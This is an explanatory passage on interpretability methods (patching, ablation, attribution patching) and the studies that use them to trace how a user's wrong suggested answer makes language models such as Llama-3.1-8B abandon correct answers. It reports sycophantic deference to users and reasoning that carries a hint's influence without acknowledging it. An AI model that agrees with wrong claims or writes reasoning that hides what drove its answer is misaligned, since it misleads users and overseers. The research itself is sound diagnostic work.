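Probability is a poorer measure than the logit difference here too. Zhang and Nanda compared the two on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads involved, including two that make the right name less likely. Patching detected both with the logit difference but missed one with probability, because the altered prompt had already reduced the probability of the right name to 0.03, and no patch could lower it by more than that. A strong hint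 could cause the same problem by pushing the probability of (D) close to zero. Patching a head that counteracts the hint could then hardly lower it further, so probability could fail to reveal that head's effect.

### When the hint adds words

The hint "I believe the answer is (B)" adds about eight tokens to the prompt, which moves every later token by the same number of places. A researcher who matched tokens by position number might therefore overwrite the activation for a bracket with the one for "helium". Tokens before the hint don't need patching, because their activations are the same in both runs.

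Chen and colleagues avoid the mismatch by patching only the last token, since both of their prompts end in the same words. They also do this between two rounds of a conversation, where the second prompt adds the model's first answer and the user's objection. All of the hint's influence on the answer must eventually reach this position, but a patch there detects it only once it has arrived. If one head copied the remark into the tokens of option (B) and a later head read it from there, patching their outputs at the last token would find only the later head.

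To patch other positions, researchers can replace the hint with text of the same length. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping the important words for similar ones, which keeps the tokens aligned and gives a prompt the model could plausibly receive. As with the baseline in integrated gradients, the choice of replacement matters, because patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. If the researcher changes only "(B)" to "(D)", patching can find the heads that carry which letter the user named, but not the heads that detect whether the user has an opinion. Changing "believe" to "doubt" would keep the letter and reverse the user's attitude to it.

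The choice of replacement can greatly affect the results. In the sentence about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output when they changed the second "John". When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three heads with almost every technique they tried. Finding nothing in a layer with one replacement therefore doesn't rule that layer out.

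### Ablation

Patching measures the difference that the hint makes to a component. In ablation, researchers measure what happens when they replace the component's usual output with zeros (zero ablation), its average over many prompts (mean ablation), or its value on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation).

Suppose a head raises the logit of "B" relative to "D" by 3 in the hinted run, by 2.2 in the unhinted run, and by 2 on average over many prompts. If later components don't react, the interventions have these effects:

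- Patching from the unhinted run removes 0.8, which is the hint's effect on this head.
- Mean ablation removes 1.
- Zero ablation removes 3, most of which the head contributes with or without a hint.
- Resampled ablation removes an amount that depends on the prompt drawn. If a user in that prompt suggests (C), the head may even bring in a push towards "C", so researchers need to average over many draws.

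Zero has no special meaning for most components, and zero ablation removes a head's constant contribution, which later layers may depend on. Mean ablation keeps that contribution, but an average of many outputs may resemble none of them. Resample ablation uses values from real runs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between matched prompts over ablation in most situations, because it controls for everything the prompts have in common. Ablation is still useful for testing whether removing a few heads for every prompt would make the model less likely to follow wrong hints, a practical question that patching doesn't address.

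### Cutting attention to the hint

Researchers can also leave a head in place and block only its access to the hint. A head computes a score for each available position and converts the scores into weights. Setting the scores for the hint's tokens to minus infinity makes their weights zero. If researchers do this at the last token in every layer, the position that produces the answer can no longer get information directly from the hint. If the model still answers (B), the hint's influence must have come through other positions, such as an answer option whose vector already contains information from the hint.

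Blocking attention to the hint from every later position closes these routes too. This is equivalent to deleting the hint, except that deletion also shifts the positions of later tokens. Comparing the complete cut with the narrow one therefore gives a rough idea of how much of the hint's influence travels through intermediate positions.

Cutting a head's attention to the hint raises its other attention weights, because they still have to add up to 1. If the head gave the hint a weight of 0.6, the cut multiplies all its other weights by 2.5. The answer may then change because the head takes in more from elsewhere, rather than because it lost the hint. As a control, researchers can cut attention to a neutral passage that receives a similar weight.

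### What can go wrong

**Unnatural activations.** An intervention can put the model into a state that no prompt would produce, which can distort the results. Zhang and Nanda show this by comparing word swaps with an older method that adds random noise to the embeddings of the important words. On normal sentences, the heads that copy the right name gave it an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they did the same with the names reversed, but after noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of the heads that control these name-copying heads. The normalised logit difference was 1.04 after the swap but only 0.49 after the noise, probably because the noise had also disrupted the name-copying heads.

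Zero ablation carries a similar risk. Even a patch from a real prompt creates an unusual mixture, because one head's output comes from a run without the hint while the rest of the model runs on the prompt with it. Researchers can check for this by trying several kinds of replacement and seeing whether other heads keep their usual attention patterns. Zhang and Nanda's tests cover only models of up to 6 billion parameters and patches that restore the normal answer.

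When researchers ablate one of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads that normally contribute little partly replace its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups restore about 70% of what is lost. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference would then appear to add only 0.6. To measure its full contribution, researchers can calculate how much its output adds directly to the logits, or hold the later heads at the values they had in the original run.

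If several heads carry the hint and any one of them is enough, patching them one at a time in the hinted run will miss them all. Researchers can instead patch activations from the hinted run into the unhinted run, or patch several components together. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring feed-forward layers. The largest effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. These tests corrupted the input with noise and measured effects in probabilities, but with other methods the excess was still typically at least 20%. A group effect does not show that every member contributes, so researchers still have to remove members and test again.

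Damage to the model can look like a partial restoration of the hint's effect. Suppose a patch disrupts the model so badly that it rates all four letters equally. The logit difference moves from −2 to 0, and the formula gives (0 + 2)/6, or a third of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the answers separately. A real restoration mainly raises the probability of (D), while damage also raises the probabilities of (A) and (C).

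After ablating heads, Chen and colleagues check how accurately the model answers unhinted questions. This guards against general damage to the model's ability to answer. But if the removed heads carry anything that users say about an answer, the model will also start to ignore correct hints and justified corrections, while its unhinted accuracy stays the same. Testing the ablated model with correct hints would reveal this.

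### Attribution patching as a shortcut

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so patching each head at the last token takes 1,024 runs per question. This is practical, and Chen and colleagues report that none of their jobs took more than four hours on a single graphics processor. But the model also has 14,336 feed-forward neurons per layer, or 458,752 in total, and patching each one at every position of a prompt would take tens of millions of runs. For searches of this size, researchers use attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023.

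Let M(a) be the logit difference as a function of one activation a, with the rest of the hinted prompt's computation as usual. Patching measures M(a_unhinted) − M(a_hinted) exactly. If M is close to a straight line between the two values, its gradient in the hinted run predicts the result:

M(a_unhinted) ≈ M(a_hinted) + (a_unhinted − a_hinted) · gradient

Subtracting M(a_hinted) from both sides gives the estimate:

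estimated effect = (a_unhinted − a_hinted) · gradient

The dot stands for the same sum of products as in gradient times input. If an activation changes from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1) and the gradient is (2, −1), the estimate is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. This would be a third of the effect in the example above, where the hint moved the logit difference by 6.

One run of each prompt gives the differences for all components, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the compute needed is about the same for ten components as for half a million.

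The estimate fails when M curves. Suppose an activation a rises from 0 to 1 and M = a + 3a². The true effect is 4, but the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 1. Saturation, which also affects gradient scores for input tokens, is another example of this problem.

### Where the estimates fail

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined these errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They write the true effect of a patch as a series, in which δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of M, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation moves:

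true effect = δ · gradient + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. In the example, the second derivative is 6, so the second term is ½ × 6 × 1² = 3, and adding it gives the correct total of 4.

Earlier corrections focused on curvature at or near the patched component, such as that of a neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). A correction based on local curvature produced errors of more than 750%. Most of the error therefore comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch.

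The full matrix H would be very large, but the correction needs only its product with δ, which a second backward pass can compute. On Pythia-410M, a small research model, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. If the change in the activation is large, the method can split it into several steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at each one.

Zhang and Wang tested the method on the name task, on factual statements, and on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which need a number above 32. Their main measure is the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results:

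| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

According to the paper, the one-step correction also reduces the error for attention heads by a median of 72% to 90% across all heads, including the many with little influence on the answer. Results for the most important heads vary much more. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error because the change in the activations was too big for a single step. On factual statements, errors of 32% to 64% remained in every model even after five steps.

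That last result is a concern for tracing hints, since the exam questions in hint experiments also test factual knowledge. But the comparison is loose, because Zhang and Wang did not test hints. They altered the factual prompts by replacing one token with a random one, a cruder change than adding a user's opinion.

They also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. In the example with M = a + 3a², the score is 3, so the estimate can't be trusted. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for rejecting them.

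Attribution patching underestimates the effect of a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names. The head's true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest among 144 heads. Attribution patching gives it 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who checked only the 20 highest estimates would have missed it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold.

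Exactly patching a small sample of components can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that, on a single prompt, the errors in the estimates for many components have the same sign. Their method patches a varied sample of components, takes the median error and adds it to the estimates for all components it has not patched. It uses the remaining time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same total time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

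The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on one set of prompts did not always work on another. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for factual statements, but increased it by 52% for the name task in Qwen2.5-7B.

Tracing a hint usually means finding the few components that matter most, and a lower average error does not necessarily help with that. In the Gemma tests, exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimated effects found nearly all of the ten most influential ones without the correction. It may therefore be enough to make a long list of candidates and patch each one exactly, although the list would have needed at least 27 entries to include the repeated-name head in GPT-2.

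## Where a suggested answer enters the computation

Chen and colleagues used patching and ablation to study the helium case and others like it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's remark begins to affect the computation at the last token of the prompt several layers before the model picks a letter, and a few attention heads carry its influence to that token. Four other studies have examined the internals of models whose answers are swayed by an opinion, a persuasive text or an expert's view. They largely agree on where the model picks the letter, but disagree about what the hint does before that point and whether it destroys the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

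### Questions that the hint flips

Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 questions from 15 MMLU subjects in the natural sciences, medicine and engineering. They left out subjects such as mathematics, where models probably use other mechanisms. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly without a hint and still chose the right content when they swapped the letters or the texts of the correct option and each wrong one. This removes questions where the model has only memorised a letter. At least one wrong opinion also had to flip the answer, and if several did, they used the one with the strongest effect.

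In Llama, 32.8% of the questions that passed the other checks also passed this last one, so the results cover about a third of the questions whose answers the model clearly knew, each paired with the wrong answer most likely to mislead it. They don't show what happens inside the model when it resists a hint.

### Changing the letter without an opinion

If patching a head restores (D), the head may have carried the user's opinion, or it may simply help to output whichever letter the model has settled on. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues added a run in which the correct letter changes but nobody states an opinion:

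| Run | Label of Helium | User's remark | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted | (D) | None | (D) |
| Hinted | (D) | "I believe the answer is (B)" | (B) |
| Label-swapped | (B) | None | (B) |

In the label-swapped run, the model correctly answers (B) because the right answer now has that label. The researchers patched activations from the unhinted run into the label-swapped and hinted runs. A component that retrieves the answer should matter in both, while one that carries the opinion should matter only in the hinted run, because only that prompt contains an opinion.

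They first replaced the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original logit difference this restored. In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17 (Llama's layers run from 0 to 31). In the hinted run, the effect began to rise around layer 12. By then the last token contained something that would push the model towards (B), although the model had not yet retrieved any answer. Retrieval starts at layer 18 in Mistral-7B and at layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, and in both models the opinion also reaches the last token before retrieval starts.

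A popular method called the logit lens misses the early step. It converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into logits as if that layer were the last. In Llama, this gives each of the four letters a probability of about 25% until layer 16, with or without the hint. The logit lens detects information only once it is in the form that the model uses for its output, so the hint may already have had an effect while the probabilities are still near 25%.

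### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues then patched the heads one at a time and measured each head's effect in both the hinted run and the label-swapped run. From layer 17 onwards, the two effects correlate at 0.85, so a head that matters when the user states an opinion also tends to matter when only the labels change. The researchers call the strongest of these heads "answer-retrieval heads". In the earlier layers, the correlation is only 0.26, and the heads with the largest effects in the hinted run are the opinion heads.

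The low correlation is weak evidence by itself, because early heads have hardly any effect in the label-swapped run, and a quantity that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything. Some early heads have a clear effect when there is an opinion and almost none when there isn't, which is stronger evidence. Linear probes also support the division between opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads. In the hinted run, they can predict the suggested answer well from the opinion heads' outputs, but not the correct answer. They can predict the correct answer from the answer-retrieval heads' outputs in the unhinted run, and the suggested answer in the hinted run.

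Because of the screening, the models follow the hint on 100% of these questions before any intervention. The table gives the share that remains after patching the strongest opinion heads together, and the largest changes in accuracy from setting any single opinion head to zero:

| Model | Still follows the hint after patching | Largest gain in hinted accuracy from one ablation | Largest loss in unhinted accuracy from one ablation |
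|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

The opinion is concentrated in very few heads in Llama and more spread out in the other two models. Getting down to 13.1% in Gemma takes 20 patched heads. Ablating several heads together in Llama removed most of the agreement with the user and hardly changed unhinted accuracy. The researchers had ranked the heads by how well the model did, with and without hints, when each was missing. This favours heads whose removal does little harm to performance, so the result shows that a set of such heads exists, but not that every opinion head is dispensable.

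All of this patching runs in one direction, so it shows that the opinion heads' outputs on the hinted prompt are necessary for much of the effect, but not that they are sufficient to produce (B).

### Copying a letter or carrying an opinion

The prompts in this experiment make copying easy. The user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model has to complete the reply "I believe the answer is (". Many models have induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Such a head could produce "B" without representing anybody's opinion.

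Chen and colleagues tested for this with repeated sequences of random tokens. They scored every head on whether it attends to the right earlier token and on whether it then copies it. None of the opinion heads in any of the three models was in the top 5% on both scores. They also repeated the head patching in Llama with other kinds of prompts and compared the early heads' effects with those in the original experiment:

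| Prompt | Correlation with the original effects | Shared heads in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion in a second turn | 0.73 | 8 |
| Description of the answer | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The free-form questions, which have no answer options, came from TriviaQA. The suggested answer was a plausible wrong guess by the model itself, and the researchers compared the logits of the first tokens of the right and wrong answers. In the two-turn version, the model first answered correctly, and the user then objected and named another option. The descriptions used none of the content words in the option they referred to. For example, instead of naming hydrogen, the user said the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars".

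The descriptions are the best evidence against simple copying, since there is no shared word to copy. The opinion heads might still carry either the answer or only a pointer to it, such as "the option the user named". To test this, the researchers took a head's output from one hinted TriviaQA question and inserted it into an unrelated one. Inserting an answer-retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer noticeably more likely. An opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect, which suggests that it mostly carries a pointer that means little in another prompt. But opinion heads come earlier, so their output passes through more layers before it reaches the logits, and this alone could weaken an inserted answer.

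Most of the opinion heads exist before a model is trained to act as an assistant. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to users. Since the untuned model lacks this training, they replaced the user's opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)." Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both versions. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the untuned model. Choosing heads by their strength in the tuned model exaggerates this gap, but the same procedure gave almost equal averages for the late heads (0.118 and 0.117). Tuning therefore seems to strengthen the influence of stated answers without changing retrieval.

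### When the user names no answer

The challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" casts doubt on the model's answer without offering another. Llama abandoned its correct answer on 38.6% of the screened questions, a rate similar to that for stated opinions. Mistral did so on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%, which left too few cases to study Gemma's heads.

This objection mostly works through other heads, as the low correlation in the table indicates. Patching some of them restores the original answer after "Are you sure?" but moves the model further from it when the user has named an alternative. In the second turn, probes can read the original answer from several of those heads. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress the original answer, allowing a different one to replace it.

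That would explain the patching results, but a probe shows only that the information is present. A more direct test would check whether the heads' outputs lower the original letter's logit. In the steering experiments by Genadi and colleagues, users objected in almost the same words, so the heads that attended to the disagreement may belong to this mechanism and have little to do with stated opinions.

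### Agreement on where the answer is chosen

Sun, Kong and colleagues studied longer attempts at persuasion in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026). They gave four models factual questions, each with a logical, emotional or credibility-based argument for a wrong option, and told the models to put accuracy before agreement. Llama-3-8B still gave a wrong answer in 46.7% of cases where it had been right without the argument.

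The researchers patched each head from the neutral run into the persuaded run. In the Llama model, head 24 in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 47 percentage points, and the next best head raised it by 12. Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-7B also had one dominant head each, and Qwen3-4B had two. Replacing only the Llama head's attention weights, and not its value vectors, still recovered 42 of the 47 points. The head therefore seems to do little more than copy the option it attends to, and persuasion works mainly by moving its attention from one option to another.

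Chen and colleagues also found that retrieval starts at layer 17 in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and they consider the two groups of heads similar. A further experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this. They used pairs of prompts in which a short context leaves a question open and a longer one settles it. Inserting the Llama head's output from the longer prompt into the shorter one produced the right answer in 44.6% of 500 pairs, and no other head raised the right answer's probability as much. The head therefore also helps the model change its answer when the context justifies it. The label-swapped run led to the same conclusion about late heads in general.

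Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, prompted models with wrong answers attributed to medical students and doctors, and used the logit lens to find the layer from which the suggested answer stays ahead of the correct one. This was layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, the same layers where Chen and colleagues located the start of retrieval. Joswin's team concluded that the hint has no measurable effect before these layers. The patching results contradict this for stated opinions, showing an earlier effect that the logit lens could not have detected.

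The same limitation applies to *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which put an opinion before each MMLU question. Seven models agreed with the wrong suggestion in 63.7% of cases on average, including on questions they could not have answered anyway. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed the hinted and unhinted runs separating between layers 16 and 19.

Wang and colleagues also patched in both directions. Patching unhinted activations into the hinted run reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and patching hinted activations into the unhinted run raised it to 47%. This shows that the internal state controls the answer, but it gives little evidence of where the hint enters, because they patched at layer 32, Llama's last. A patch there should swap the answers whatever happened earlier. If Llama had the lowest agreement rate among the seven models, 46.6%, the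 patch reproduced its ordinary hinted behaviour.

### Two routes to the retrieval heads

Sun and colleagues disagree with Chen's team about how the hint reaches the dominant heads, which choose the answer. They replaced the key words of each argument, such as "Nigeria", with anonymous descriptions and patched activations between the two versions at the tokens of the answer options. Patching a small band of layers below the dominant heads had a large effect, and some heads in those layers attend to the key words. When the researchers held the dominant heads' attention fixed, most of this effect vanished. On their account, persuasion changes the vectors of the options along a single direction, which draws more of the dominant heads' attention to one option.

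The two accounts can both be right. How much a head attends to an option depends on how well the vector at the current position matches the vector at the option, and a hint can change either one. Opinion heads write to the last token, while the heads in the persuasion study write to the options. The order of the text also limits which vector a hint can change, because a token can only take in information from earlier positions. The arguments come before the options, so they can affect the options' vectors. In Chen's two-turn prompts, the user's remark comes after the options and can't change their vectors.

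Neither team has run its analysis with the order reversed, although order affects behaviour. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end made all five models tested defer more often, by up to 9.9 percentage points. The increase for Llama-3.0-8B was only 2.6 points.

Chen and colleagues are a little harsh in criticising the persuasion study for tracing the early stage to a band of layers without identifying a compact set of heads. In that study, Sun and colleagues did change the models' answers by patching a small group of those heads together. They also found, like Chen's team, that the hint doesn't have to name its target. When they replaced names with descriptions ("Herodotus" became "the Father of History"), persuasion worked less often, in 33.6% of cases for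 Llama, but the same heads still had the largest effects.

### Whether the hint erases the correct answer

Joswin and colleagues go further and claim that an authority's hint erases the model's representation of the correct answer. They trained probes to predict the correct letter from the residual stream in runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with one. On the questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy in the late layers fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing.

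A simpler explanation for this result is that the probe may have learned to read the model's choice, which is the same as the correct letter in any unhinted run the model gets right. On flipped questions the model's choice is wrong by definition, so such a probe would be wrong almost every time. Training new probes on the hinted runs would better test whether any trace of the correct answer is left.

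Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that a persuaded model still has information about the right answer. They trained a small correction that adjusts the dominant heads' attention, using two features of the tokens those heads attend to. It raised accuracy by 12 to 41 percentage points on new persuaded prompts, and the models kept at least 95% of their correct answers on unpersuaded prompts. The correction may work partly by recognising the option that the argument favours, but the model must still have some information about which of the other three is right to choose correctly among them.

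The authority study also added the difference between a question's hinted and unhinted activations to the unhinted activation, at layer 17, 28 or 29 depending on the model. This flipped 63% to 82% of answers. The sum is exactly the hinted activation, so this is ordinary patching from the hinted run into the unhinted one. It tests sufficiency, which Chen's experiments do not, although at a depth where retrieval has already begun.

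The average difference over all questions flipped at most 7%. Joswin and colleagues infer from this that no general "trust this more" direction exists. But the suggested letter varies between questions, so averaging may cancel most of the pushes towards "A", "B", "C" and "D". Averaging separately for each suggested letter would be a fairer test.

### Does the speaker's expertise matter?

Joswin and colleagues report that the physician's wrong hints reduced accuracy on medical exam questions to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma. They put the unhinted baseline at about 60%, but they also say that these figures cover only questions the models had answered correctly, so the baseline should be 100%. Hints from people with less training had less influence. In Gemma, a chief resident's hints flipped 291 answers, a third-year student's 117 and a first-year student's 68.

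Wang and colleagues found almost no such effect. Whether users called themselves beginners or experts changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4%, and the internal activations for the different levels of expertise largely overlapped. They concluded that models don't encode the user's expertise.

That conclusion is too broad, because both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B and the medical titles clearly affected it. Joswin and colleagues point out that their speakers have recognised professional roles in the subject of the question, whereas the other study often paired an expert in one field with a question from another. Joswin's prompts also report the expert's view in the third person. Wang's team found that first-person opinions were on average 13.6% more persuasive than third-person ones, so grammatical person alone would predict a weaker effect for the doctors. The studies differ in too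 many ways to tell which difference matters, and it would help to put the physician into the first study's otherwise unchanged prompts.

### Heads that respond to falsehood

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) appears to contradict Chen's ablation results, in which removing heads made the models agree less. Pandey identified a set of heads connected with sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and set their outputs to zero. The model's rate of agreement with users' false beliefs then rose from 28% to 81%.

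The difference comes from how each study selects its heads. Pandey compared prompts where the user states a wrong opinion with prompts where the user states a correct one. Both contain an opinion, so the comparison selects heads that respond to whether the opinion is true. Chen and colleagues raise this objection themselves and say that the heads likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion. On that reading, the two results are consistent, because removing heads that carry the opinion weakens the pressure to agree, while removing heads that signal an error weakens the model's resistance to that pressure.

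Much of Pandey's own evidence supports this. In each of twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, he ranked the attention heads by how differently they respond to right and wrong opinions, and again by how differently they respond to true and false statements. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 also matched those for another task that required judging correctness, but only 5 matched when the task no longer required it. For opinions on contested questions, where no answer is correct, the top heads overlapped again, but they wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction, and removing them had small and inconsistent effects.

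Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. His experiments give less support to his further claim, that the same heads detect a false statement and drive agreement with it, because the model agrees more when those heads are removed. He also argues that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, because removing them left Gemma's accuracy at judging facts almost unchanged (69% before, 70% after). On the same check, Qwen3-8B scored 50% both before and after, which is what guessing between true and false would produce, so that result can't show that any knowledge survived.

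In his larger models, at 70 billion parameters, removing the shared heads no longer had a clear effect on behaviour, probably because other components could do the same job. Chen's three models are much smaller, and in a larger model the opinion signal may also be harder to remove by ablating a few opinion heads.

### Answers without reasoning

Chen and colleagues force an immediate answer in their main experiment, so there is no chain of thought for the hint to influence. The other studies share this limit in their main measurements. Wang and colleagues ask for a single capital letter, and Sun and colleagues insert a model turn containing a promise to reply with only one letter. Joswin and colleagues read the probabilities of the option letters directly, and Pandey compares activations at the last token of the prompt.

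Only the authority study also prints examples of written reasoning, and they suggest that hints can act at different points. In one, Gemma works out that a diabetic patient's urine should be low in bicarbonate, then picks the physician's option, which lists it as high. The model clearly still has the correct knowledge, and the hint seems to take effect only when it chooses a letter, much as in the experiments without reasoning. In another, Qwen attributes a newborn's caramel-like odour to maple syrup urine disease without the hint, but with the hint it names a different disease, whose treatment is the suggested answer. Its own text therefore supports the wrong option before it chooses a letter, so patching the last token with an activation from a run that contains the same text would not remove that part of the hint's influence.

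## Whether the hint acts directly or through the written reasoning

A hint can change the answer through the written reasoning, as it seems to have done when Qwen named the wrong disease for the newborn. It can also change the answer directly, as in Gemma's reply about the diabetic patient. Researchers can measure the two effects separately by swapping the written reasoning between the hinted and unhinted runs.

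### Four combinations of prompt and reasoning

A researcher first stores the reasoning that the model writes with the hint and the reasoning that it writes without it. Putting each text after each prompt gives four combinations. The model's probability of the suggested answer might be:

| | Unhinted reasoning | Hinted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.35 | 0.80 |

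The total effect of the hint is the difference between the two ordinary runs, 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. To get the direct effect, the researcher adds the hint to the prompt but keeps the unhinted reasoning. To get the indirect effect, the researcher leaves the hint out but swaps in the hinted reasoning:

direct effect = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15

indirect effect = 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35

These add up to 0.50, and the remaining 0.10 is the interaction. The hinted reasoning raises the probability by 0.35 when the prompt contains no hint, but by 0.45 when it does. The share of the total effect that passes through the reasoning can therefore be correctly reported as either 58% (0.35 out of 0.60) or 75% (0.45 out of 0.60). Reporting all four probabilities is safer.

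The interaction can also be negative. If either the hint or the hinted reasoning were enough by itself, every combination with at least one of them might give 0.80. The direct and indirect effects would both be 0.60, and the interaction −0.60. If the model needed both, each would have an effect of zero on its own. As with two attention heads that can replace or depend on each other, an effect of zero doesn't show that a route plays no part.

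"Direct" means only that the effect does not act through the words of the reasoning. When the hinted prompt is placed before reasoning written without the hint, the model recomputes the vector at every token of that reasoning, and attention heads can copy information from the hint into those vectors. If the model later uses this information to choose its answer, the influence counts as direct, even though it passed through the token positions of the reasoning.

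### The balance depends on the hint

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects for reasoning that contained no words referring to the hint. The hints were a professor's opinion, a metadata tag, and a subtler pattern of black squares marking the correct option in several worked examples and the suggested answer in the new question.

The direct effect was usually larger for the metadata tag, and the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares. Results for the professor's opinion were mixed, and the two effects were often similar in size. In Gemma-3-4B, the direct effect of the opinion was clearly larger on two of three datasets, while in Llama-3-8B the indirect effect was larger on two. In both models and in Llama-3.2-3B, the opinion's indirect effect differed significantly from zero on every dataset. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B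 also showed an indirect effect for all three hints. Written reasoning can therefore pass on the influence of a hint it never mentions, which is part of why Zaman and Srivastava argue against automatically calling such reasoning unfaithful.

Their explanation for the difference is that the tag gives the answer away, so the model can copy it and write a justification, while the black squares leave the reasoning more to do. Another of their tests supports this. They kept the hint in the prompt but replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, using only cases where the model had switched to the suggested answer without acknowledging the hint. These are the shares of answers that then changed, with the two datasets combined:

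| Hint | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 9% (17 of 193) | 27% (44 of 165) |
| Metadata | 0.2% (1 of 659) | 12% (36 of 306) |
| Black squares | 37% (14 of 38) | 61% (71 of 116) |

With the metadata tag present, Llama-3.3-70B almost never needed its reasoning to give the suggested answer. But the reasoning it wrote with the tag present also made that answer more likely when the tag was absent. Both results can hold if either the tag or the reasoning is enough on its own to produce the answer, as in the example with the negative interaction.

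For Qwen-3-32B, which ran in its reasoning mode, the indirect effect of the metadata tag was negative on both datasets. When placed in the unhinted prompt, the reasoning Qwen wrote with the tag made the suggested answer less likely than the reasoning it wrote without the tag. For example, if the 0.55 in the first table were 0.12, the indirect effect would be −0.08, but the model would still give the suggested answer 80% of the time in the ordinary hinted run. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that reasoning may play a suppressive role in such models. Qwen may have argued for its original answer and then given the one in the tag anyway, but an average over many questions can't confirm that.

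They also measured how much the hint lowered the combined probability of the other options. By this measure, the indirect effect exceeded the direct effect in more settings. So the hinted reasoning works partly by ruling out the other options, or at least by leaving out steps that would have supported them.

It is less clear which part of the reasoning matters. In most of the printed examples, the reasoning ends with a sentence such as "So, the answer is: (B) No". If the researchers swapped that sentence along with the rest, the model could have copied the answer from it without using the argument, and the indirect effect would still be large. Adding any sentence to a prompt can also change the reasoning, so comparing two texts may pick up changes unrelated to what the hint recommends. Cutting the reasoning off before it states an answer would help with the first problem, and repeated sampling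 would reduce the second.

### A bias spread over many sentences

A hint may change a model's conclusion by changing only a few words of its written reasoning. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the question is what kind of electrical path a computer needs to operate. Without a hint, the model writes that the path must be complete, or "closed", and answers correctly. With a metadata tag pointing to "open", it writes almost the same first steps, but then says the path must be unobstructed and concludes it must be open.

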